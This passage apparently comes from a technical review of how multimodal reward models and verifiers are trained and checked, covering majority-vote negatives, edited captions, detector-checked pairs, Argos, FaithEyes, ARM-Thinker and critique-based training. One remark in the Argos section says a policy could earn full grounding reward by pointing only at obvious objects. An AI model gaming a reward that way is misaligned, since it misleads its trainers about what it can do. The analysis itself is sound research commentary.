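Changing "the answer is A" to "the answer is D" makes a poor negative, because the result may be obviously wrong, and changing a descriptive detail doesn't imitate a mistake in reasoning. For multiple-choice, numerical and other short-answer questions, Lin and colleagues therefore use the model's agreement with itself:

1. Sample 16 answers to the question from the VLM.
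2. Find the most common answer, and discard the question unless at least five samples gave it.
3. Make that answer the chosen one, and pick a different answer at random as the rejected one.

A threshold of three identical answers gave similar final results but required more training data. Generating the data and training the judge took about 400 hours on H100 GPUs in total.

A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer, in which case the preference label is backwards. Li and colleagues tested an 8B model on 500 difficult questions about photographs, and about half of the questions involved counting or positions. On average, 85% of the model's samples for a question agreed, yet the most common answer was wrong for about a third of the questions. A threshold of five out of 16 would catch few of those errors, though easier questions would produce fewer false labels.

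Surprisingly, judges trained on majority labels did better than judges trained on correct ones in Lin and colleagues' comparison. They built a second set of pairs from the datasets' answer keys, so that the chosen answer was always right and the rejected one always wrong. Judges trained on the majority pairs did 8.6% better on average on the reasoning part of VL-RewardBench, and 9.5% better on visual question answering in Multimodal RewardBench.

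Part of the majority set's advantage came from its size. Lin and colleagues train only on written judgements that reach the expected verdict, and more of the majority pairs passed this filter. When they cut the majority set to the size of the other set, its advantage shrank but didn't disappear. To explain the rest of the advantage, they suggest that a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one case the judge correctly preferred the accurate transcription of a long number, but only because that answer also described the font and colour. The judge never mentioned the extra zero in the other answer. Majority labels don't solve this problem, since a judge can reach those verdicts for bad reasons too.

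A more likely explanation, which Lin and colleagues mention only briefly, is that an answer key may require distinctions that the model can't yet make. Requiring five matching answers removes many of the questions where the model is guessing, and a judge may learn more from the questions that remain. The result comes from one 11B model, whose reasoning score changed by about three points between rounds of training, so it isn't strong evidence against using correct answers where they exist.

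### What a choice of negatives teaches

Li and colleagues give a mathematical account of how negatives shape a verifier. Let x be the image and prompt together, and y an answer. Write p(y | x) for the probability that y appears as the chosen answer, and q(y | x) for the probability that the method of making negatives produces y. With their loss, which also compares answers to different prompts, the best possible score is

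s*(x, y) = (1/β) log [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] + C,

where β is a constant that scales the scores inside the loss and C is any constant. In words, the ideal verifier scores an answer by how much more common it is among the chosen answers than among the negatives. This is called a density ratio. Quality affects the score only if it affects that ratio.

The derivation is short. Take any two examples, a and b, each consisting of an image, a prompt and an answer. In the training data, a is chosen and b rejected with a frequency proportional to p(a)q(b), and the reverse happens with a frequency proportional to p(b)q(a). The loss is lowest when the verifier's predicted probability that a is better matches how often a was the chosen one:

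σ(β(s(a) − s(b))) = p(a)q(b) / [p(a)q(b) + p(b)q(a)]

Solving for the scores gives

β(s(a) − s(b)) = log [p(a)/q(a)] − log [p(b)/q(b)],

and the formula for s* satisfies this for every pair of examples at once.

For example, one of Li and colleagues' edits changes "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Suppose that 80% of captions for this photograph correctly say red and 20% say blue, and that the edit always swaps the two colours. "Red" then makes up 80% of the chosen captions and 20% of the negatives, a ratio of 4, and "blue" has a ratio of 1/4. With β = 1, the verifier scores the red caption higher than the blue one by log 16, or about 2.8, even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. The horses are equally common on both sides, so they don't affect the score. If the edit also shortened captions, length would affect the ratio and the verifier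 would learn to use it.

The result assumes that the verifier can give any answer any score and has unlimited data. A linear head on a frozen model meets neither condition. The two answers in a comparison must also be independent, which they aren't when a caption is compared with its own edited copy. Those comparisons make up one eighth of Li and colleagues' batches, and including them lowers the margin in the fence example from log 16 to log 11. Finally, it must be possible for any answer to appear as either the chosen or the rejected one. The caption of an unrelated image would never be chosen, so its ideal score would be minus infinity, and only the limits on the head's weights keep its actual score finite.

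For a linear head, Li and colleagues derive a more practical version. The head's weights follow the average difference between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers, and pairs that the head still gets wrong count most. So the head learns the differences that appear most consistently in those pairs.

The ratio can still depend on length even when the chosen and rejected captions have the same overall distribution of lengths. Suppose the chosen captions are short for landscapes and long for portraits, and the rejected ones are the reverse. The two sets could have identical lengths overall, but a verifier could still tell them apart by using length together with the subject of the image.

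### Comparing kinds of negatives

Captions of other images are the easiest negatives to get, since every captioned dataset is full of them. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM on these negatives, and it reached 99% accuracy at telling the right caption from the wrong one. On Multimodal RewardBench it scored 55.9%, while the same VLM with no training scored 56.3% when they used the probability it gave each answer as that answer's score. The difference could be due to chance, but near-perfect accuracy on the training task clearly didn't help on the benchmark. A model fine-tuned on edited captions of the same image scored 58.2%.

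According to the density-ratio formula, a verifier trained to reject other images' captions learns how strongly a caption is associated with an image. Li and colleagues use a simplified model to show that such a score can rank accurate and inaccurate captions on the same topic equally. In practice, the score may still reflect some detail. "Red fence" should be more common in captions of red fences than in captions generally, so an ideal verifier would score a caption of a red fence higher for mentioning it. But training rarely requires the verifier to use the colour, because if a photo shows horses by a red fence, the horses are enough to rule out a caption about a bowl of soup.

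Li and colleagues also compared their edited captions with RLAIF-V, using 15,000 pairs from each and the same 2B model. The Multimodal RewardBench column leaves out visual question answering. It also leaves out safety, which turned out to depend on length.

| Training pairs | What they trained | New pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
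| One-word edits | Linear head | 82.0 | 57.4 | 70.9 |
| Mixed edits | Linear head | 92 | 58.4 | 67.9 |
| RLAIF-V | Linear head | 55.1 | 54.4 | 66.0 |
| RLAIF-V | Whole language model | 63.7 | 61.3 | 73.5 |

With a frozen model, the one-word caption edits beat the curated pairs by roughly 3 to 5 points in most of these comparisons, including on the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, even though RLAIF-V was designed to target hallucination. Fine-tuning the whole language model on RLAIF-V put it ahead, except on the VL-RewardBench pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V, where the one-word edits still led slightly, at 74.7% against 72.7%.

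These results don't show that edited captions contain more information than curated preferences. The linear head hardly learned to separate the RLAIF-V pairs, getting only 55% of new ones right, and learning more from them seems to require changing the model's internal features. The edited captions are also longer, at 204 tokens against 86, so the comparison matches the number of pairs but not the amount of text.

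Varying the difficulty of the edits by changing one word, three words or every editable word (13.6 on average) made almost no difference to overall accuracy on either benchmark. The choice of which facts to change mattered more. Li and colleagues used CLIP, an older model that measures how well text fits an image, to rank edits by how much they lowered the caption's score. They trained one head on the quarter of pairs with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. The two scored 60.3% and 59.7% on the same five categories of Multimodal RewardBench. On VL-RewardBench, the head trained on large drops was 6.4 points better on hallucination (78.4% against 72.0%) and 6.6 points worse on reasoning (56.8% against 63.4%).

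The two heads were quite different verifiers despite similar scores on one benchmark. CLIP processes only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of the pairs the edit came later than that, so the heads may differ partly because one learned from edits near the start and the other from edits near the end.

### Removing differences in style

Zhang and colleagues designed DT2IT-MRM to keep ratings by a strong model while removing differences in style. For each prompt, they pick one VLM at random from a pool of six and sample several answers from it, so the chosen and rejected answers normally come from the same model. GPT-5.2 then scores the answers together on six criteria, including accuracy, helpfulness and completeness. It receives a reference answer and must also produce its own.

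The next step varies the preference strength. If all the answers to a prompt score badly, a randomly chosen proprietary model is given the reference answer and generates a better response. If all of them score well, Zhang and colleagues add visual noise to the image and have the original VLM answer again, which gives a worse answer in the same style. Finally, they have GPT-5.2 score each answer again separately, so that the order of the answers can't affect the score, and keep only the pairs where both rounds of scoring agree on the better answer. This leaves 337,000 pairs. Using a proprietary model to replace bad answers brings back some of the original problem, because the chosen side then comes from a strong model that has seen the reference answer.

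Scoring the answers together gave a reward model 76.1% accuracy over three benchmarks combined. Adding answers of varied quality raised this to 76.9%, although it also added 50,000 pairs. The second round of scoring raised it to 78.7% while removing 68,000 pairs, so the unreliable labels in those pairs probably hurt accuracy more than the extra data helped. Zhang and colleagues didn't separately test using one VLM per prompt, so it is unknown how much controlling style contributes.

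They also compared their pairs with equal numbers from public datasets, again over the three benchmarks combined:

| Public dataset | Pairs | Accuracy with public pairs | Accuracy with DT2IT-MRM pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
| MMPR v1.2 | 337,000 | 65.9 | 78.7 |

How pairs are built seems to matter much more than how many there are, since training on 50,000 DT2IT-MRM pairs worked nearly as well as training on 337,000. But DT2IT-MRM also used a newer rater, newer models to generate the answers, and reference answers, any of which could explain much of its lead. The reference answers may have been especially useful, because GPT-5.2 scored 74.1% when it judged the benchmark pairs without them, less than the reward model trained on its ratings.

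The order of answers can distort a test as well as a training set. Zhang and colleagues report that the original evaluation of R1-Reward always placed the better answer first. When they tested the model themselves, it scored only 50.8% on VL-RewardBench and 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. These scores may be too low, because the model often got stuck repeating itself and they couldn't extract a verdict. Even so, the scores cast doubt on the published results that made R1-Reward look strong on safety and coding. Zhang and colleagues also note that BaseReward's reported scores on VL-RewardBench are inconsistent, because the category scores imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, not the reported 82.2%.

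Zhang and colleagues drew another 133,000 pairs from datasets in which people had compared two generated images. Each input contained both images and the original text prompt, and asked which image was better. The chosen and rejected answers were statements such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2". Adding these pairs raised combined accuracy from 78.7% to 79.4%.

Adding about 472,000 unchecked public preference pairs from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID, MM-RLHF and WildVision-Battle lowered the model's accuracy from 79.4% to 75.5%. Zhang and colleagues then used several reward models to estimate the strength of each preference and reversed the labels that these models' scores contradicted most strongly. They kept the pairs whose labels matched their own reward model's preference, and had several VLMs vote on the rest, with the answers shown in both orders. After two rounds, accuracy reached 80.5%.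 The final training set had only 13,000 fewer pairs than the unchecked one, so most of the improvement must have come from changing labels rather than discarding pairs.

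## Checking pairs with object detectors and other vision models

Most of the methods described so far for checking preference labels rely on more VLMs, which may misread an image in the same way as the VLM that produced the answer. Vision experts, models specialised in one visual task such as detecting objects, are likely to make different mistakes. They also check basic perception, and *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that VLM judges fail mostly at this rather than at reasoning.

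A developer can use a vision expert either once, while building the training pairs, or every time a model produces an answer or a judgement. VL-GenRM uses detectors only while building its training data.

### How VL-GenRM builds its pairs

Zhang and colleagues drew about 10,000 samples from three public datasets, which contain long image descriptions, conversations about photographs, and questions about images with a lot of text in them. Each sample has an image, a prompt and an answer, which becomes the chosen answer. The rejected answer takes several steps:

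1. A weak VLM answers the same prompt.
2. A language model lists the objects that this answer names with certainty. If the answer mentions a white car that perhaps belongs to a hotel guest, the list should include the car but not the guest.
3. Two detection tools look for objects in the image. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a text prompt, and Detectron2 is a software library whose standard detectors recognise a fixed set of categories.
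4. If the answer names an object that the detectors didn't find, the pipeline labels it a hallucination and keeps it as the rejected answer.
5. A stronger VLM re-examines the remaining answers, using the image and the list of detected objects, and labels each one "Correct" or "Incorrect". The incorrect ones also become rejected answers.
6. If the weak VLM's answer was roughly correct, the pipeline discards it and alters the chosen answer instead. It picks two objects in the chosen answer, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a text-only language model, replaces them with other objects.

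The deer description probably came from the last step. The prompt for this step is a request for "any other objects" and doesn't include the image, so the new object could also be in the photograph. Replacements can also be too easy to spot. In another of the paper's examples, the question is which sport a person on a snowy slope is attempting, and the two answers are "Skiing" and "Basketball".

### What the detectors miss

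Step 4 rejects an answer if the detectors miss even one of the objects it names, so long answers are more likely to fail. Suppose the detectors find each object that is present with probability 0.9, independently of the others. A correct answer that names five objects then passes with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the rule wrongly rejects it 41% of the time. With ten objects, it does so 65% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, because a dark or crowded photograph makes every object harder to find. That would lower the error rate for five objects towards 10%, the rate if the detectors always found either all the objects or none.

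The effect on the training data depends on how often the weak VLM is right. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30 out of 100 answers are correct, 35 name an absent object and 35 are wrong in some other way. Suppose also that each answer names five objects and that the detectors never report an object that isn't there. The rule then flags the 35 answers with absent objects and 41% of the other 65, or about 62 answers. About 12 of those, one in five, are correct answers that the verifier will learn to reject.

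The VLM in step 5 could catch some of these false labels, but it only checks answers that have passed the detectors. Checking the flagged answers too would take only modestly more computation for 10,000 samples.

The detectors also check only whether an object is present. A description of a blue fence passes if the photograph shows a red one, and "three horses" passes if there are two. Of the human corrections used in RLHF-V, 47% concerned positions, numbers or attributes, which this rule can't check. Detectors return each object's location, which could settle some questions about count and position, but the rule compares only names. It also can't check the wording of a sign or an inference, such as a claim that two people are arguing.

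The VLM in step 5 can check colours and counts, but its prompt allows minor inaccuracies and plausible claims that the object list can't confirm. An answer with one wrong colour may therefore count as correct, in which case the pipeline replaces it with an altered copy of the chosen answer. This stops the verifier from learning to reject mostly accurate answers, but it also removes realistic mistakes about colour and number from the data and adds more wrong objects.

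### Results with and without the checks

Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on the pairs before and after checking, without critiques, and report these accuracies on VL-RewardBench:

| Base model | Training pairs | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | Raw | 53.6 | 70.1 | 46.9 | 61.8 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Checked | 51.4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 67.3 |
| InternVL-4B | Raw | 51.4 | 77.2 | 53.1 | 67.3 |
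| InternVL-4B | Checked | 53.0 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 67.9 |

Checking the pairs raised Qwen's overall accuracy by 5.5 points, mostly by improving hallucination detection. InternVL gained 0.6 points, or about eight of the benchmark's 1,250 pairs, which could easily be chance, and its hallucination score fell slightly. InternVL trained on raw pairs detected hallucinations nearly as well as Qwen trained on checked pairs, so the checks may matter most for a base model that learns badly from noisy data.

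Part of Qwen's 5.5-point gain may come from a different training method rather than cleaner data, because the raw-pair figures match the paper's DPO results.

Even if the gain is real, the experiment doesn't show whether it came from removing false labels or from adding altered answers. The altered answers could be especially useful on this benchmark, because its hallucination category includes pairs from POVID, which also uses inserted errors. Zhang and colleagues compared the wording of their training data with the benchmark's and concluded that overlap doesn't explain the improvement, but this comparison could miss cases where both datasets insert the same kinds of error into different sentences.

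Zhang and colleagues attribute VL-GenRM's weak reasoning scores to its reliance on object detection. A plausible reading is that detectors can't supply the examples a verifier needs to learn about reasoning. The detectors can't have made reasoning worse, because checking the pairs raised the reasoning score on both base models.

### Comparing a whole caption with the image

A check that compares the entire caption with the image could cover more than objects. Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, use one to decide which of a VLM's own outputs are good enough for further training. The VLM describes the image, reasons about the question and then answers it. Their method, PerceptEval, uses FG-CLIP, a variant of CLIP, to score the description against the image. It also extracts any text in the image with optical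 character recognition and scores how similar the description is to that text. The description has to pass both tests, with thresholds that depend on how much of the image the text covers.

This method can handle posters and documents, which are difficult for an object detector. But one score for a long description may hardly change when a single word is wrong, and it doesn't show which word. Sharma and colleagues report improvements of up to 16% over ordinary self-training. Their method also changes the order in which the model learns from easy and difficult examples, so the checks may not account for all of the improvement.

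### Argos

In reinforcement learning, the policy constantly produces new outputs, which a check on the original training data can't cover. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces Argos, a verifier that uses expert vision models to score outputs during training. Argos is a VLM that chooses scoring functions to suit each output, using a prompt that describes the functions and their limitations.

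The policy gives coordinates for the objects it mentions in its reasoning. For a photograph, the grounding score, which measures whether those coordinates are right, works like this:

1. A detector looks for the object that the policy named and returns a box around it.
2. A segmentation model, which finds the exact pixels belonging to an object, traces the outline of the object in the box.
3. The policy's point scores 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 if it doesn't.
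4. The grounding score, G, is the average over all the points.

Detectors may work poorly on charts and maps, so Argos replaces the detector with a model trained to point at things. For video, a larger model also checks whether an event happens in the part the policy cites.

Argos then combines G with a reasoning score, R, which is the probability that a larger model gives to the policy's answer after the policy's reasoning. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0. With the weights that Tan and colleagues chose, a correct answer gets

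(1 + G + 0.1R) / 2.1.

If two of four points are on target and R is 0.8, the reward for a correct answer is 0.75. If all four points miss, it is still 0.51, about half the maximum. The policy gains nothing from pointing accurately if its answer is wrong.

A detector's mistake does less harm in Argos than in VL-GenRM. With the same illustrative detector, five correctly placed points would get an average grounding score of 0.9 if each missed object scored zero, whereas VL-GenRM's rule would reject the whole answer 41% of the time. The weakness of Argos is that G includes only the points the policy outputs, so a policy could get full marks by pointing to one obvious object and giving no coordinates for the doubtful ones.

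Tan and colleagues' 7B model scored 85.3% on CounterCurate, which tests whether models can tell left from right and up from down, compared with 61.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL. The grounding score probably contributed little to this improvement. In a smaller experiment with 1,500 training samples, a policy rewarded only for correct answers scored 82.5%, and adding the grounding score lowered this to 81.9%. Across the eight benchmarks in that experiment, the grounding score raised four results, lowered three and left one unchanged, for an average gain of 0.2 points.

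The effect on the coordinates was clearer. In another small experiment, Tan and colleagues rewarded the policy only for correct answers, and the coordinates quickly became less accurate, even though the policy had already learned from examples with accurate coordinates.

### FaithEyes

Some VLMs can crop an image to look at part of it more closely before they answer, but the crop may have nothing to do with the answer. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only about half of the correct answers came with at least one crop of the region the question was about. Without such a crop, the models could still be right by guessing or by using the full image.

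In FaithEyes, the VLM checks each of its own crops using a separate prompt that contains only the question and the crop. It judges whether the crop shows what the question asks about. The prompt omits the reasoning that led to the crop, so a persuasive argument can't influence the verdict. The system then adds the verdict and a short explanation to the main reasoning. If the crop is unhelpful, the system removes it, and the model can try again or return to the original image.

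The verdicts also affect the reward during training. If two of three crops are helpful, the tool score is 0.67, and with a weight of 0.2 it adds 0.13 to the reward. Unlike Argos, FaithEyes gives this bonus even when the final answer is wrong. FaithEyes makes its crops by writing short programs. When Wang and colleagues limited the bonus to correct answers, up to 18% of these programs failed to run, and the model eventually stopped using tools.

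To test the verdicts, Wang and colleagues trained a version that left them out of both the reasoning and the reward. It averaged 76.1% accuracy on three perception benchmarks, compared with 79.4% for the full system, and 48.4% on three reasoning benchmarks, compared with 51.3%. Using a much larger VLM to judge the crops made almost no difference to accuracy, so a 7B model seems good enough for the job.

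The crops improved much more. On HR-Bench 8K, a test with very large images, the share of correct answers with at least one helpful crop rose from 4.6% to 53.1%. These figures may overstate the improvement somewhat, because Wang and colleagues used the same model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, both to decide which crops were helpful and to write the explanations from which FaithEyes learned to judge crops.

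Each check uses about 1,500 tokens, yet FaithEyes used fewer tokens in total than the three similar systems it was compared with. On HR-Bench 8K, it averaged 14,269 tokens per question, and the next lowest average was 16,514. It made slightly fewer crops and didn't keep processing the unhelpful ones.

### Judges that call tools

A judge can use the same kinds of tools to compare answers. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7B judge that can zoom in on an image, search a long document or run a program to check a text. The judge reasons about the two answers, calls a tool and examines the result, repeating these steps until it reaches a verdict.

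In one example, the question is which zip code people should send a complaint form to. The two answers are 89104 and 89706. Without tools, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the first, citing a Las Vegas address. ARM-Thinker searched the document, received images of five pages, found a mailing address in Carson City with the zip code 89706, and chose the second.

The supplement to *ARM-Thinker* (2026) explains how the judge's tools work. The document search uses a version of CLIP to find the most relevant pages and joins them into one image. The zoom tool crops the area that the judge specifies and doubles the size of very small crops. Another 19 tools are simple programs that check requirements such as a word limit or a required phrase, so their results don't depend on how accurately the judge interprets images.

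Ding and colleagues first trained the judge on examples of tool use from stronger VLMs and then used GRPO. Rewarding only correct verdicts and proper formatting led to about 0.7 tool calls per judgement and 77.5% accuracy. A fixed bonus for calling a tool raised these to about 1.15 calls and 78.5%. An extra reward for successful tool calls that accompanied a correct verdict gave the best results, with about 1.12 calls per judgement.

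On ARMBench-VL, a benchmark that Ding and colleagues built for judges with tools, the original Qwen model scored 46.1%. ARM-Thinker scored 59.2% with its tools switched off and 64.6% with them on. Training accounts for 13.1 points of the improvement, and access to tools during the test accounts for 5.4. Giving the original model access to tools lowered its score to 44.3%.

ARM-Thinker scored highest on following instructions (73.8%), where it could use the exact text checks. It scored only 52.4% on questions about long documents, even though it could search them. Most of those questions have two answer choices, so this score is close to chance.

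On VL-RewardBench, ARM-Thinker scored 67.8% overall, compared with 72.3% for VL-GenRM. It scored higher on reasoning (64.8% against 58.8%) but lower on hallucination (72.0% against 82.4%). The comparison with tools switched off didn't include this benchmark, so it is unclear whether the tools helped.

Researchers have also applied the idea to judging generated images and video. *VR-Thinker* describes a reward model that retrieves visual evidence as it reasons, because putting all of it in the initial prompt takes up too much space and forces developers to leave out frames.

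### When to check

The gains aren't directly comparable, because VL-GenRM and ARM-Thinker measured the accuracy of a judge, while Argos and FaithEyes measured the accuracy of a policy.

| System | When it checks | What it checks | Gain from the checks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VL-GenRM | While building the training pairs | Whether named objects are present | 5.5 on Qwen, 0.6 on InternVL |
| Argos | After each output during training | Whether coordinates match the named objects | 0.2 on average over eight benchmarks |
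| FaithEyes | After each crop, in training and use | Whether the crop shows what the question asks about | 3.3 on perception, 2.9 on reasoning |
| ARM-Thinker | During each judgement | Image details, document pages, text requirements | 5.4 on ARMBench-VL |

Checking the training pairs takes by far the least compute. Once trained, Zhang and colleagues' verifier can judge any number of answers without a detector, while ARM-Thinker has to keep calling tools. At the rate seen in training, ARM-Thinker would make about 63 tool calls for the 56 pairwise judgements needed to rank eight answers.

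Tool calls are easier to justify when the verifier can't see the evidence without them. If an image is too small for its fine print to be legible, better training pairs won't help, but zooming in might. A tool adds little for a photograph in which a zebra fills a third of the frame. A judge can also check claims without tools. MJ1, from Kumar and colleagues, does this by comparing claims with its own description of the image. This avoids the tool calls, but if MJ1 misreads a detail when it describes the image, the error can carry over into the check.

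Data checks could also complement checks during judgement. ARM-Thinker's general training pairs came from LLaVA-Critic, and GPT-4o-mini generated the wrong answers for its tool-use data, so the judge might benefit from cleaner pairs. Ding and colleagues didn't test this.

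## Training on written critiques and filtering them by rejection sampling

The critiques used to train a verifier can come from people or from a larger VLM. A careful annotator can take several minutes to write one, while a large VLM is much faster but may misread the image. Developers can also use rejection sampling, where the verifier writes its own critiques and only those that pass a test are kept. The test usually checks only whether the verdict is right, so a critique that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason can still pass.

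### LLaVA-Critic's explanations

GPT-4o wrote the critiques for LLaVA-Critic in two formats. In 72,782 examples, it graded a single answer and justified the grade, using prompts that Xiong and colleagues adapted from seven existing benchmarks. The other 40,100 or so examples compare two answers. The preferences between them came from VLFeedback's ratings or human annotators, so GPT-4o only had to explain them. About 5,000 of the comparisons are ties, which Xiong and colleagues included to discourage LLaVA-Critic from giving too much weight to minor differences.

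One of LLaVA-Critic's training images shows a small train in a park. One answer says the train has six cars and another says it has four red ones. GPT-4o ranked the second answer higher, explaining that its count is right. When GPT-4o graded that answer by itself, it gave a score of 85 and suggested that the caption "could mention that the train is stationary rather than traveling". But the answer describes the train as traveling, so if the train is stationary, GPT-4o treated a false statement as a missing detail. Both answers make this claim, and GPT-4o's comparison of them doesn't mention the problem. LLaVA-Critic therefore learned from at least some critiques that excuse or overlook errors.

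In the comparisons, the training text gives the preference first and the reason second. A language model generates text in order, so the reason can't influence the preference. The reasons could still help during training, because the loss covers both parts. For example, learning to explain that an answer has the wrong number of cars might make the model more sensitive to the number of cars. Xiong and colleagues didn't test this, because every version they trained had reasons in its data.

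They did vary the kinds of judgement in the training data. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a benchmark of human evaluations, the original 7B model agreed with people on 55.0% of comparisons, leaving out ties. Training raised this to 65.9% with comparisons alone, 66.4% with single-answer grades alone, and 68.9% with all the data. Training on grades improved the model's comparisons as much as training on comparisons did, which is a little surprising, though there were also more examples of grading.

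Training brought LLaVA-Critic's scores much closer to GPT-4o's. Across seven benchmarks, their average correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.73 for the 7B model and from 0.63 to 0.75 for the 72B model. A 7B version trained on 53,000 examples, less than half of the data, reached 0.71. On 2,000 human comparisons from WildVision Arena, a site where people compare VLMs' answers, the 7B model's accuracy excluding ties rose from 64.0% to 72.2%, almost as high as GPT-4o's 73.4%.

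### MM-RLHF's human notes

Zhang, Yu and colleagues started with critiques written by people in *MM-RLHF* (2025). More than 50 annotators spent two months scoring and ranking answers to about 30,000 prompts and writing down their reasons. Questions that called for long answers took them more than eight minutes on average. Their notes were accurate but short, and using them directly as training targets didn't help much. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o expand each note, with strict instructions not to add speculation. This is easier than GPT-4o's task in LLaVA-Critic, because the annotators had already identified what was good or bad about each answer.

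The reward model has two output layers. The VLM's original last layer generates a critique, c, and a score head then computes a number, r, from the image, question, answer and critique. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

critique loss = −log p(c | image, question, answer)

score loss = −log σ(r(y⁺, c⁺) − r(y⁻, c⁻))

Here y⁺ and y⁻ are the chosen and rejected answers, and c⁺ and c⁻ are their critiques. The score loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with a critique added to each input.

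During training, the score head always receives the expanded human critique, a technique called teacher forcing. This protects it from the poor critiques that the model generates early on. In use, however, the score head receives the model's own critiques, which may contain kinds of mistakes that were absent from its training data.

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on 170 pairs from their own dataset. The last column gives the share of test examples where the model ranked every pair of answers correctly.

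| Version | Pairs correct (%) | Every pair correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 74 | 50 |
| Score head, no critiques | 75 | 50 |
| Critiques trained on the original notes | 79 | 57 |
| Critiques trained on the expanded notes | 85 | 67 |
| Same model, given human critiques during the test | 93 | 87 |

Learning from critiques seems to have helped, and expanding the notes helped further, but the effect is probably smaller than the last column suggests. The results by category imply a test set of 46 examples. With that number, every overall figure in the column matches its categories except the one for the model without critiques, which is given as 50% when its categories give 57%. The original notes may therefore have made no difference on this stricter measure.

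The bottom row shows that the score head uses the critique, but it isn't a fair measure of a verifier, since a human note about why an answer lost reveals much of the ranking. Human critiques removed about half of the remaining errors, so many of those errors came from the model's own critiques. The exception was the safety pairs, where human critiques raised accuracy only from 66% to 69%. This suggests that the score head hadn't learned what makes an answer unsafe, even when given an explanation.

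The model's 11-point lead over GPT-4o also depends on the test. On VL-RewardBench, the model averaged more than 11 points below GPT-4o across the three categories.

To reduce the effect of bad critiques, *Generative Verifiers* averages the probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques of each math solution. For the MM-RLHF model, however, averaging lowered accuracy. *MM-RLHF* attributes this to occasional inaccurate critiques, but a single critique could be just as inaccurate, so this doesn't fully explain why the average would be worse. One possible reason is that r has no upper or lower limit. If four critiques of a good answer lead to scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 and −9, the average is −1.35, so one bad critique outweighs three good ones. A probability is always between 0 and 1, so one critique out of 32 can't change the average by more than about 0.03.

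### VL-GenRM's two prompts

For VL-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-VL-72B-Instruct write critiques of both answers in each pair. They tried two prompts, each containing the image, the question, the answer and a list of detected objects, with a warning that the list is incomplete.

The first prompt asks for a critique that lists only "crucial and obvious" errors, with reasons. Leaving out an object counts as an error only if the object is important, rather than part of the background. The prompt doesn't reveal whether the answer was chosen or rejected, and it tells the model not to judge the answer's overall correctness.

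The second prompt also includes the verdict, Yes or No, and asks for a step-by-step explanation of why the answer is or isn't high quality. Zhang and colleagues call these explanations "descriptive".

They trained verifiers on each kind of text and compared them with verifiers trained on the same checked pairs without critiques. The figures are accuracies on VL-RewardBench:

| Base model | Critiques | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
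|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-7B | None | 51.4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Justifying a given verdict | 44.8 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL-7B | Crucial errors only | 54.6 | 78.5 | 62.3 | 70.9 |
| InternVL-4B | None | 53.0 | 76.6 | 56.0 | 67.9 |
| InternVL-4B | Justifying a given verdict | 48.1 | 67.4 | 58.8 | 62.4 |
| InternVL-4B | Crucial errors only | 55.7 | 80.4 | 59.4 | 71.4 |

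The choice of prompt made a difference of 13.9 points on Qwen and 9.0 on InternVL. Training on justifications was worse than training without critiques. Scores fell on general questions and especially on hallucination, where Qwen lost almost 18 points. Reasoning scores still improved on both models, so writing something before the verdict may help with reasoning problems even when the writing isn't very good.

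Critiques of crucial errors added 3.6 points on Qwen and 3.5 on InternVL. These gains are a better estimate of what critiques contribute than VL-GenRM's 7.8-point lead over the yes/no verifier in the paper's comparison of methods. That lead also reflects further rounds of training and a weaker yes/no verifier than the one trained on checked pairs here.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure of the justifications to inherited modality bias and negative example amplification, but they don't show how either would affect one prompt more than the other. A simpler explanation is that a model that already has the verdict doesn't need to examine the image. It can write a plausible complaint for a No or some praise for a Yes, and the result may be convincing even if it omits the observation that would have settled the question.

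False labels make this worse. If a detector's miss has put a correct answer among the rejected ones, the 72B model has to explain under the second prompt why that answer is bad, which it can only do by inventing a fault or exaggerating a small one. Under the first prompt, it can correctly report no serious errors. The verifier still trains on the wrong label, but not on a false description of the image.

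Training also differs from use, because the 72B model was given the verdict before it wrote the justification, while the verifier has to generate its justification before its verdict. If the training texts usually open with approval or disapproval, the verifier effectively has to pick a verdict in its first few words, before generating any analysis, and then justify it. LLaVA-Critic's training texts also justify a known preference, but its comparisons avoid some of this harm because they put the verdict first, so a weak explanation can't affect it.

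Extra information doesn't always make a model's critiques worse. GPT-4o had annotators' notes on specific faults when it wrote MM-RLHF's critiques, whereas a model can learn from a bare "No" only that there is a fault somewhere. The known verdict also may not have been the main problem in VL-GenRM. The first prompt asks only for errors, while the second asks for a step-by-step account, which is likely to be longer and give the 72B model more chances to hallucinate. Adding the verdict to the first prompt, and changing nothing else, would help distinguish between these explanations.

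### The fine-tuning loss

The first stage of VL-GenRM's training fine-tunes the whole verifier on the critiques and verdicts. The loss has two terms, which Zhang and colleagues took from *Generative Verifiers*:

L = L_SFT(all examples) + λ L_SFT(chosen answers)

For one example in the first term, the SFT loss is

−log p(critique | image, question, answer) − log p(verdict | image, question, answer, critique).

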